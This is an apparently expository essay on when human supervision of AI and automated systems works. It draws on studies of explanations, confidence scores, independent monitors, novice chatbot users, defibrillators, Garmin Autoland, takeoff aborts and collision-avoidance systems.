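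Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no additional benefit from explanations once people could see the AI's prediction. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

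*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations seemed most convincing to people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right.

Some explanations help. In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations referring to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent. Zhang describes an experiment in which 200 people had to work out a person's profession from a short biography. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the decision was easy, but this benefit shrank as decisions became harder, and for the hardest decisions explanations tended to increase that reliance.

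These results make sense if an explanation helps only when checking it is easier than solving the problem again. A doctor can quickly confirm from a blood test that a patient's potassium is high, but can't quickly check a claim that "the overall picture suggests sepsis". Even an accurate explanation may leave out stronger evidence against its conclusion. In the nursing experiment, highlighting the relevant readings made no significant difference when they were shown with a misleading prediction.

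Confidence scores have a better record. Zhang writes that showing the AI's uncertainty has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on the AI, but warns that an AI can be wrong with high confidence.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 100 answers as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. A doctor who reviews only those 100 might correct 24 errors and wrongly change 4 of the 70 correct answers. This would reduce the total from 50 errors to 30, with the doctor reviewing a tenth of the cases.

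But 20 confident errors would reach patients without review. If the uncertain answers included only 5 of the 50 errors, the same doctor would correct about 4 errors and introduce about 5 new ones, so the review would do slightly more harm than good. A confidence score is therefore worth displaying only after a test has shown that most of the errors, or at least the most harmful ones, are among the answers marked uncertain.

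### Supporting the process instead of the answer

When a tool recommends an answer, the operator tends to start from that answer and look for reasons to accept or reject it. Zhang calls this backward reasoning and proposes that tools help people gather and interpret information so that they can reason forward to their own answer. The pilots he interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they did not want to question every recommendation.

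*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a flight simulator study of 32 professional pilots. The pilots had to choose where to land when they could not continue to their destination. All had a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway conditions, remaining fuel and other facts. One group had only the table. A second also received recommendations in an emergency. A third had coloured hints about possible problems, which they could also use during normal flight, and a fourth had both.

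In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool favoured nearby Hanover, which looked sensible. It did not account for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg that would also divert to Hanover, where space was running out.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Table alone | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
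| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group with just the table. With eight pilots in each group, the experiment is too small to show that hints are safer than recommendations, but it suggests that a recommendation can stop professionals from considering something they otherwise would have. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI ignored anything outside the table, so a general warning about the tool's limits was not enough.

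The hints could mislead too. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. One pilot thought the Berlin runway was fine but said the red made him look at Hanover.

Recommendations also did not save time compared with hints. When an engine failed, pilots with any of the AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the table alone, although the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both hints and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. Zhang and colleagues think the hints had helped these pilots prepare a plan during normal flight, and the recommendation then confirmed it.

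Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was its quick overview. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system had included in its evaluations, such as whether the fuel figure covered the final reserve. Showing this beside each figure would take little work, and a pilot who knows that the figure excludes the reserve can allow for it.

Process support requires an operator with the time and knowledge to reach an answer, and it can't reveal that the facts in the table are wrong.

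### A second channel that fails differently

Revealing a hidden error requires new evidence, which an independent channel can provide. This is a separate sensor, model or rule that checks the original one. For example, a second pressure gauge can reveal that the first is stuck, and a simple rule can shut down a plant when its temperature passes a limit, whatever the AI recommends. The system should compare the channels automatically, because operators may not. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert could have checked five other indicators.

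The benefit depends on how often the second channel fails in the same cases as the first:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose an AI monitor misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous faults in a plant, and a second monitor checks for the same faults.

| Second monitor | Faults it catches among the 50 | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fails independently and misses 10% of faults | 45 | 5 |
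| Shares a sensor that caused 20 of the misses, and misses 10% of the other 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Has similar training and misses 60% of the faults that the first misses | 20 | 30 |

A designer who assumed that the two monitors fail independently would expect 5 undetected faults, but there would be 23 if the monitors shared a sensor. Improving the second monitor's software could remove only 3 of those, because both monitors receive the same bad reading in the other 20. Giving each monitor its own sensor would remove many more.

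Models that learned from the same examples may make the same errors because they may have picked up the same mistaken rule. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike if the models were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

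Buying the second model from another company may not stop the two models from making the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the first model than one from the same family. Adding the checker raised the score by 10 points where the two models' errors were least alike and by 3 points where they were most alike, although the study compared only six set-ups.

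Song (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, after planting 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material and one by another developer's model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify most of the records of the original model's reviews.

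Showing an operator two channels that only seem independent can be worse than showing one. In the used-car experiment, the same model assessed both the photographs and the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, people treated the agreement as confirmation, and displaying them cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5 to 25 per cent. When the assessments disagreed, displaying them made no difference.

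A second channel also raises false alarms. If each of two independent monitors raises one on 2 per cent of normal days and either can shut down the plant, needless shutdowns rise to almost 4 per cent of those days. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate these shutdowns, but the plant would then keep running through any fault that either monitor missed.

### When supervision is not a safeguard

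An organisation can find out whether supervision works by testing its own operators with the finished display, under a normal workload and with the time they would really have. The test cases should include planted errors, some of them hidden. If operators catch fewer of the errors than required, the organisation can try another display and test again.

It should also repeat the test after people have used the tool for a while. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI's help. They relied more on its wrong answers as they went on, even when the researchers split the work into ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

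If no affordable display raises the catch rate above break-even, a person's approval is not a safeguard. The remaining options are to let the AI take over with independent monitoring, or to do the task without AI.

In the plant example, suppose an operator working without AI would miss 25 of the 1,000 faults. The AI alone would miss 50, but adding the independent monitor would reduce that to 5. Adding the similarly trained monitor would reduce it only to 30, so in that case the plant would do better to keep the operator working without AI. Even the independent monitor would help only if the plant had a safe response to its alarms, such as an automatic shutdown.

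## Should novices be given more automation than experts?

The argument for giving novices more automation is that they do the task worse alone, catch fewer of the machine's errors, and may fail to use even correct advice from it. If all of this is true, the same AI could be a good adviser for an expert and a good replacement for a novice.

Suppose an AI is wrong 8 per cent of the time. An expert supervising it catches half of its errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct answers. A novice catches a fifth of its errors and wrongly changes 10 per cent of its correct answers.

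| Error rate | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 6% | 20% |
| Supervising the AI | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| AI working alone | 8% | 8% |

With these invented rates, the expert should supervise the AI and the novice should let it work alone. There is some evidence that experts are better at catching errors. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. It is less clear how well novices use correct advice. If they used it well, decision support could bring them up to the AI's level without a takeover.

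### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two medical scenarios each, from a set of ten that doctors had written about common conditions. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice.

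The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
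| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that the control group named one at most about 48 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all participants, about 43 per cent of these choices were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

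Some accuracy was lost because participants did not tell the models enough. When the models had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition at least 90 per cent of the time, but only 66 to 73 per cent of the time in conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those 16 did the participant mention more symptoms later.

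Participants also left relevant conditions from the conversation out of their answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations on average, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their answers. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

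The models also made mistakes that a novice could not easily spot. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to get emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Someone who sees only the second answer has no reason to doubt it. But some participants did steer the model away from a mistake.

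The models' results when working alone do not establish that the chatbot should make the decision, because those models had a complete description written by doctors. A model advising someone at home has to rely on what that person types, and letting it make the decision would not give it more information. Even with the complete description, GPT-4o chose the wrong level of care about 35 per cent of the time.

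Questioning the patient is a better task for the AI to take over. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. A chatbot could ask a full set of questions before it offers any opinion. The patient would no longer have to work out what to mention, but would still decide whether to call an ambulance.

Developers would have to test such a chatbot on real people. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time. Its results also did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

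The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and far stronger models have appeared since. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but aren't sure real users would benefit. Users might get better questions and more consistent answers from a newer model, but they could still choose badly among its suggestions. The participants also read about symptoms instead of feeling them. A real patient could describe the pain in more detail, but might also be too frightened to describe it well.

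The experiment also doesn't show that novices use advice worse than experts do, because it included no experts. The doctors in Goh's trial gained only two points from using GPT-4, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did.

### Stronger and weaker chess players

Chess allows a more direct comparison because players' ability is easy to measure. In the experiment behind *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, tournament players evaluated positions from past games, then saw an adviser's answers and could revise their own. Good advice did not help weaker players catch up, even though they had more to gain from it. One reason was that they lost more than stronger players did by sticking to their first evaluation when the adviser's was better.

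The form of the advice also matters. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe their experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed the player the best move at critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only told the player that the moment was critical (an "attention signal"). Players also played some games without help.

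Action signals improved the immediate move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less but also improved the moves that followed. Both were better than no help.

Expert players got over 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Weaker players benefited less from attention signals and often needed more explicit help. This makes sense, because a warning that a position is critical helps only someone who can find a good move by thinking harder. An inexperienced nurse who is told that something is wrong with a patient may look carefully and still not know what to do.

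The experiment therefore supports giving novices more explicit advice, but it does not show what happens when the advice is wrong, because the chess AI was extremely accurate. A wrong action signal could do much more harm to a novice than to an expert who recognises a bad move. It is also unclear from the summary whether the decline after an action signal was worse for weaker players, who are the most likely to become confused.

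Correct advice can even harm a novice who does not know how to continue. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), explain this with the Bellman equation, a standard formula for decisions made in sequence:

value of an action = immediate gain + expected value of what follows

A chess program normally calculates the second term as if the player will continue perfectly. The researchers instead calculate it from how the person is likely to play. If the AI can step in only once, the best move to recommend is the one with the highest value calculated this way. If it can step in several times, they suggest prioritizing the moments when the person's usual choice differs most from what would work best for that person.

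For example, suppose an aggressive move wins 95 per cent of the time if the player continues correctly. A novice finds the right continuation only 40 per cent of the time and wins 20 per cent of the time after missing it, so the move gives the novice a 50 per cent chance of winning. If a quieter move gives the same novice a 65 per cent chance, it is the better recommendation. But if the machine played all the remaining moves, the aggressive move would win 95 per cent of the time.

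Automating one step of a task can be worse for a novice than automating none of it, even when automating every step would be best. For example, a passenger who is told how to begin landing a plane is in serious trouble if the instructions then stop.

### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets members of the public give an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping. The user sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock would help, a decision an untrained person could not make.

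According to St John, a New Zealand ambulance service, the decision whether to give a shock is automatic in every AED. A semi-automatic AED delivers the shock only when the user presses a button, whereas a fully automatic one delivers it by itself. The semi-automatic model is at level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and the fully automatic one is roughly at level 6 because the user can still prevent the shock by switching the device off.

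In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) compared the two kinds in a randomised trial. They asked 236 medical students in their first weeks at university to use an AED on a manikin without instruction. The students tried again a week later, after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation that did not cover the particular device.

| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
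|---|---|---|
| Average time to shock, before the lecture | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Average time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |
| Delivered a shock safely, before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Delivered a shock safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The fully automatic model was slower, and its built-in delay of three extra seconds explains only part of the difference. According to figures that Beckers and colleagues cite, each minute without treatment reduces survival by about 10 per cent, so an eight-second delay would reduce it by a little over 1 per cent. That reduction is worth accepting if the automatic model prevents even a few users from failing to deliver the shock.

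But automating a step helps only if the user knows the device will do it. In the second test, three of the 118 students with the fully automatic model failed to deliver a shock, while nobody with the semi-automatic model failed. The voice prompts had confused the three students, who looked for a shock button and switched the device off by pressing the wrong button.

Some people worry that a fully automatic AED might shock a bystander, since the rescuer does not control when the shock comes. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation* (Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues, 2008) tested this by having someone touch the manikin's arm while an untrained person used the device. Both the rescuer and the bystander were clear of the manikin in 34 per cent of cases with the fully automatic model and 18 per cent with the semi-automatic one. Both results are alarmingly low, and the size of the difference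 is uncertain because the researchers excluded 26 of the 176 participants. But the trial does not support the idea that having to press a shock button makes untrained rescuers safer.

In *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, the manufacturer Avive gives times for groups of the same size as those in this trial. The average delay between attaching the pads and the first shock was 22 seconds with the fully automatic model and 24 with the semi-automatic one. The longest delays were 29 and 99 seconds, respectively. If these figures are right, automation made little difference to the typical user but a large one to the slowest.

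Evidence from real emergencies is more informative. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,114 recordings from AEDs used between 2012 and 2014. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times and were wrong 44 times. No shock followed the advice in 59 cases. The user failed to deliver it in 33, someone had removed the AED in 17, the user pressed the off button in eight, and there was another cause in one.

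By these counts, the human step added more errors than it prevented. The device correctly advised a shock 1,047 times, and the patient did not get one in 41 of those cases. The other 18 undelivered shocks had been wrongly advised. In effect, the human step caught 41 per cent of the device's wrong advice to shock and wrongly overrode about 4 per cent of its correct advice. At those rates, it would reduce errors only if more than about 9 per cent of the device's advice to shock were wrong, and the actual figure was 4 per cent.

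Failing to give a needed shock is also far more harmful than giving a wrong one. Only two of the shocks that followed wrong advice changed the heart's rhythm, whereas a patient who needs a shock and doesn't get one may die. The 18 avoided shocks were not necessarily the result of good judgment, since removing the AED for any reason also prevents a wrong shock.

Zijlstra and colleagues recorded 129 errors, 93 of them caused by users or the circumstances of use. A fully automatic AED would clearly have prevented the 33 in which the user failed to deliver the shock. It might not have prevented users from removing the device or switching it off, as the three students did, and it would not have prevented the 34 cases in which a user's mistake led the device to give wrong advice. These counts support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that fully automatic AEDs may prevent most errors.

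The users in these emergencies were probably not all novices. *The contribution of lay rescuers in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, 2018) describes a system that texts trained volunteers, asking them to take AEDs to nearby patients.

Users make many mistakes in steps that neither kind of AED performs. In the simulation reported in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 94 per cent of users did not clear other people away before the shock. More than a quarter left the covers on the pads, which makes an AED useless even if its decision is perfect. Almost as many put the pads in the wrong place.

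Studies disagree about how well novices use an automated external defibrillator (AED). In one, almost 96 per cent of students starting medical school delivered a shock without instruction. But Dong, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator* that most untrained people cannot use an AED effectively. When they retested participants after three months, only 26 per cent of those aged 55 to 65 succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The studies may disagree because students starting medical school are probably an unusually capable group of novices.

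### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over much more of the task. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that a 1999 Learjet crash inspired it. The plane had lost cabin pressure, the pilots stopped responding, and all six people on board died. When a passenger presses one button, the system chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It can also activate automatically after the cabin loses pressure.

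Garmin designed Autoland for people who know nothing about flying. The company worried that frantic passengers would interfere with the flight controls, so it had them talk to air traffic control through a touchscreen that keeps their hands away from those controls.

Airliners have landed automatically for decades, but their systems need two or three copies of important equipment and specially equipped airports. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard of reliability for Autoland because it was for emergencies in which no pilot could fly. If Autoland crashed in 1 of 100 such emergencies and a passenger at the controls crashed in 90, using Autoland would prevent 89 crashes. But if a competent crew crashed in only 1 of 1,000, replacing the crew with the same system would make a crash ten times as likely.

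Autoland made its first real emergency landing on 20 December 2025, with a competent crew aboard. A Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically. According to the company that operated the aircraft, the pilots left Autoland in control because the situation was complex and they wanted to use every available tool. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

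Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. This led to incorrect early news reports that the pilots had been unable to fly (Ryan, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*).

The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies in which a pilot is incapacitated, although pilots may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The crew's decision may have been sensible, but the system was badly suited to supervision by professional pilots. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. The manual also didn't mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would want to know.

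A passenger loses little from these restrictions, but a pilot loses information and options, so automation that suits a novice can be wrong for an expert. Ideally, the system would identify who is at the controls. If the crew could press a button to report that they were conscious, the system could correct its radio message and give them back the radio.

The landing showed that the system works in a real emergency, but not whether a frightened passenger would find the button, press it and then leave the controls alone.

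### When the device is outside its limits

The main argument against giving novices more automation is that they can't tell when it has reached its limits or take over the task when it has. For example, a pilot who sees another aircraft on the runway can cancel Autoland and climb away, but a passenger may not notice the danger and could do nothing about it if they did.

*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports on 285 patients, in whom the automated defibrillator detected 94.9 per cent of the rhythms that needed a shock. It missed about one in 20, and an untrained rescuer would have no way of knowing that its advice not to shock was wrong.

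Suppose that a tenth of cases are outside the limits of the earlier AI with an error rate of 8 per cent, and that it is wrong in 62 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others. An expert who recognised the cases outside its limits and handled them personally, with the usual error rate of 6 per cent, would reduce the overall error rate from 8 to 2.4 per cent. A novice who did the same would reduce it to 3.8 per cent, but the novice can't recognise these cases.

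The expert benefits more from being able to take control back, but the novice still does much better with the AI's 8 per cent than with the 20 per cent of working alone. The objection is a better argument for building a device that recognises its own limits, or for letting an expert watch remotely, than for making novices supervise the device, since someone who can't tell when it is wrong can't supervise it.

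The objection is decisive in some cases. If the device were wrong more often than the novice overall, perhaps because most cases were outside its limits, the novice would do better without it. A novice might also use the device to attempt something they would otherwise leave to an expert. If someone is considering treating chest pain at home with a chatbot's help, the right comparison is often with a doctor's care rather than with what the person would do alone.

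Trainees are a special case because they will later have to do the work themselves, and they lose practice when the AI takes over. A hospital might therefore give a trainee less automation than would be safest for the patient at that moment, with an expert nearby to catch mistakes.

### Which tasks suit a takeover for novices?

Takeover is easier to justify when the decision is narrow, because testers can cover most of the situations the device will face. An AED only has to decide whether a heart rhythm needs a shock. Because a medical chatbot must handle any symptom, described in any words, by a patient with any medical history, good results on ten scenarios are weak evidence of how it will handle the next case.

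Good sensors matter even more when the user is a novice. The pads of an AED measure the heart directly, and Autoland gets its position and the weather from instruments and data links, so neither relies on the user to report what is happening. Chatbots did badly in Bean's experiment partly because they relied on novices to describe the situation. A home device that measured blood pressure and heart rhythm itself would be a better candidate for takeover than a chatbot that asked the patient to describe them, provided the patient could put the device on correctly.

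The device also needs a safe fallback for uncertain cases. An AED can withhold the shock while the rescuer continues chest compressions and waits for an ambulance. Withholding a shock can harm a patient who needed one, but it leaves them no worse off than without an AED. A chatbot could similarly tell people to see a doctor whenever it lacked important information. That would be safer for each patient, but Bean and colleagues warn that too many referrals could overwhelm health services.

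Autoland has no such safe default, because an aircraft can't stop in the air and wait for help. Its use is justified because a passenger without it would almost certainly crash. If a device had no safe default and a novice had a reasonable chance of managing without it, it would have to be about as reliable as the experts it replaces before anyone gave it to a novice.

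## When is there too little time for a human decision?

There is too little time for a human decision when waiting for it does more harm than the person's judgment prevents. This can happen even if the person judges better than the machine, because a good decision may be useless if it comes a second too late. During a takeoff, the better decision-maker can change from the pilot to the computer within seconds.

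### An engine fails during takeoff

Every takeoff has a decision speed, called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to abort. If the aircraft has already reached V1, it may not be able to stop on the runway, so the pilot should take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing.

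The rule is simple, but Inagaki writes that pilots have only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time they must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies aborting the takeoff and pull back the throttles. An aircraft at 140 knots covers 72 metres every second. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can cause symptoms like those of an engine failure. In a paper on the same problem, Inagaki notes that every year some aircraft overran the runway after pilots aborted inappropriately.

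His mathematical model starts from the moment the alert sounds and compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. It allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation, and for pilots who hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is true. The loss from a wrong or late decision can also vary with the situation.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, one alert in five is false, and below V1 the computer aborts after every alert. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts and never dismisses a real one, but hesitates in 10 per cent of cases. Far below V1, hesitating does no harm because plenty of runway remains. Just below V1, a pilot who hesitates brakes too late and runs off the end of the runway. One needless abort at low speed counts as one unit of harm.

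| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless abort | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of hesitating | 0 | 100 |
| Computer's expected loss | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Pilot's expected loss | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.45 |

At low speed the pilot does better than the computer, because he can take an extra second to decide and so avoids half of the needless aborts. Just below V1, with the same judgment, he does about ten times worse than the computer. He should keep the decision there only if he would hesitate in fewer than about 1 in 200 cases.

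Between these speeds, either the pilot or the computer could be the better choice. Suppose a needless abort counts as a loss of 3, which makes the computer's expected loss 0.6. If one hesitation in ten carries the aircraft past V1, the pilot's expected loss is about 1.3 and the computer should decide. If only one in fifty does, the pilot's expected loss is about 0.5 and the pilot should decide.

Inagaki proved that the decision to abort a takeoff after an engine failure should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The pilot should have authority when the plane is far below V1, the highest speed at which a takeoff can still be safely aborted. The computer should have it when the plane is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

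To apply this, an airline would need to know how often alerts are false and how often its pilots hesitate, which it could measure in a simulator. The computer in the example also reacts only to its engine sensor, while a pilot may see another aircraft on the runway. That is a good reason to leave the pilot in charge for most of the takeoff roll, but a weaker one in the last second before V1, when the pilot has hardly any time to act on what he sees.

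### Would a better display be enough?

Part of the difficulty is that an "engine failure" alert means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, so pilots have to work out which applies, and they sometimes get it wrong. Inagaki showed that if pilots are to keep authority throughout, the display has to support the decision directly, for instance by showing "Go" or "Abort".

In a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between the person and the computer. This makes sense because a clearer message only saves the pilot from having to interpret it. The pilot must still notice it, decide whether to believe it and act. A pilot trained to obey "Abort" instantly would save more time, but then the computer would in effect be making the decision.

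Trading authority can itself cause problems. Inagaki cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted people's performance. In a takeoff, authority would pass only once, when the aircraft reached a speed that designers could fix in advance.

Experimental results are mixed on whether the person or the computer should start the switch to automation. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to automate a tracking task. But Harris and colleagues found that it may be better for the computer to start the switch when the workload can jump unexpectedly, as in most emergencies. They also found that tired people were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to.

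The person and the machine can also work against each other if it is unclear how control passes between them. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land anyway. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it, so the autopilot pulled the aircraft up harder as he pushed it down harder. An operator who may have to overrule a machine within seconds needs a method that works on the first attempt.

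### Approval or veto

When a system lets a person review what the machine proposes, the designer has to choose what happens if the person does not answer in time. At level 5 on Sheridan's scale, the machine waits for approval, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action.

Take the earlier AI with an error rate of 5 per cent, which a person's checking reduces to 3.95 per cent. Now suppose that the person is late in 10 per cent of cases, and that doing nothing in those cases counts as a failure. If the system waits for approval, the failure rate is

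0.9 × 3.95% + 0.1 × 100% = 13.6%

If it acts unless vetoed, the late cases have only the AI's own error rate:

0.9 × 3.95% + 0.1 × 5% = 4.1%

| Share of cases in which the person is late | System waits for approval | System acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.96% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 52% | 4.5% |

Once the person is late in more than about 1.1 per cent of cases, waiting for approval leads to more failures than letting the AI act alone, which fails in 5 per cent of cases. When the AI acts unless the person vetoes it, lateness only raises the failure rate gradually towards that 5 per cent.

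These figures assume that the person is late at random. People are more likely to run out of time on difficult cases, where the AI may also do worse. Suppose the AI's overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but it is wrong in 30 per cent of the cases in which the person is late and about 2.2 per cent of the others. The person would then miss the hard cases and review the easy ones, where there is little to correct. If they still catch 40 per cent of the errors they review in time and change 1 per cent of the correct answers to wrong ones, the veto arrangement fails in 5.1 per cent of cases, slightly more than the AI alone.

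The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. When the person is late, acting is the better default only if

AI's error rate × cost of a wrong action < cost of doing nothing

If the AI's error rate is 5 per cent, letting it act is better than doing nothing only if a wrong action is less than 20 times as harmful as doing nothing. A cooling system that starts a spare pump unnecessarily passes this test easily. A weapon that may fire on an airliner could fail it, although doing nothing is also extremely harmful if a missile is approaching the ship. In that case, the designer needs a good estimate of the AI's error rate in exactly the situations where people run out of time.

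Inagaki describes a simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a nuclear plant where a steam generator tube had burst. Closing off the coolant flow at a pipe involves sending a command to a valve, moving the valve and checking that it has moved. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time for the sequence. Level 7, where the computer acts and then tells the operator, was best for the operator's workload. A designer could therefore choose either level, depending on whether speed or workload matters more at that moment.

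### Systems that act when the operator does not

The ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft takes control by default, but only after it has warned the pilot and the pilot has failed to pull up. The designer's main problem is how long the system should wait. An aircraft losing height at 100 metres per second needs another 100 metres of clearance for every second the system waits. If the system acts early, however, it will take control from pilots who were about to pull up or were flying low on purpose.

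Needless activations can easily outnumber useful ones because crashes are rare. Suppose one low pass in 100,000 would end in a crash and the system takes over needlessly in one pass in 1,000. It would then take over needlessly about 100 times for every crash it prevented. Pilots might switch it off and lose its protection. If the system waited until almost the last moment it could still save the aircraft, nearly all attentive pilots would already have responded, and most of its activations would prevent crashes.

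Automatic emergency braking in cars follows the same logic. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers almost 21 metres in that time and hits the obstacle before braking. If a computer reacts in 0.2 seconds, the car travels about 3 metres before braking and another 12 under hard braking, so it stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. Waiting for the driver's approval would remove this advantage.

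Needless emergency braking is more dangerous than a needless warning, because a driver following closely may hit the car from behind. The car should therefore warn early, when a false alarm does little harm, and brake only when its own driver is about to run out of time.

A driver can also lose time by waiting to see what the automation will do. Inagaki gives the example of a car whose cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in and the driver thinks the system has detected it, she may not brake, although the system is still following the original vehicle. By the time she realises this, it may be too late. Inagaki suggests that the display should show which vehicle the system is following. That would help a driver who looks at it in time, but if the new car cuts in too abruptly, a collision can happen even when both the driver and the system have detected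 it.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

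TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, so its advice is safe only if neither crew does the reverse. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given. The Russian crew had only seconds to choose between the controller's order and the conflicting one from TCAS. If the aircraft had flown the TCAS manoeuvres automatically, they would probably have missed each other.

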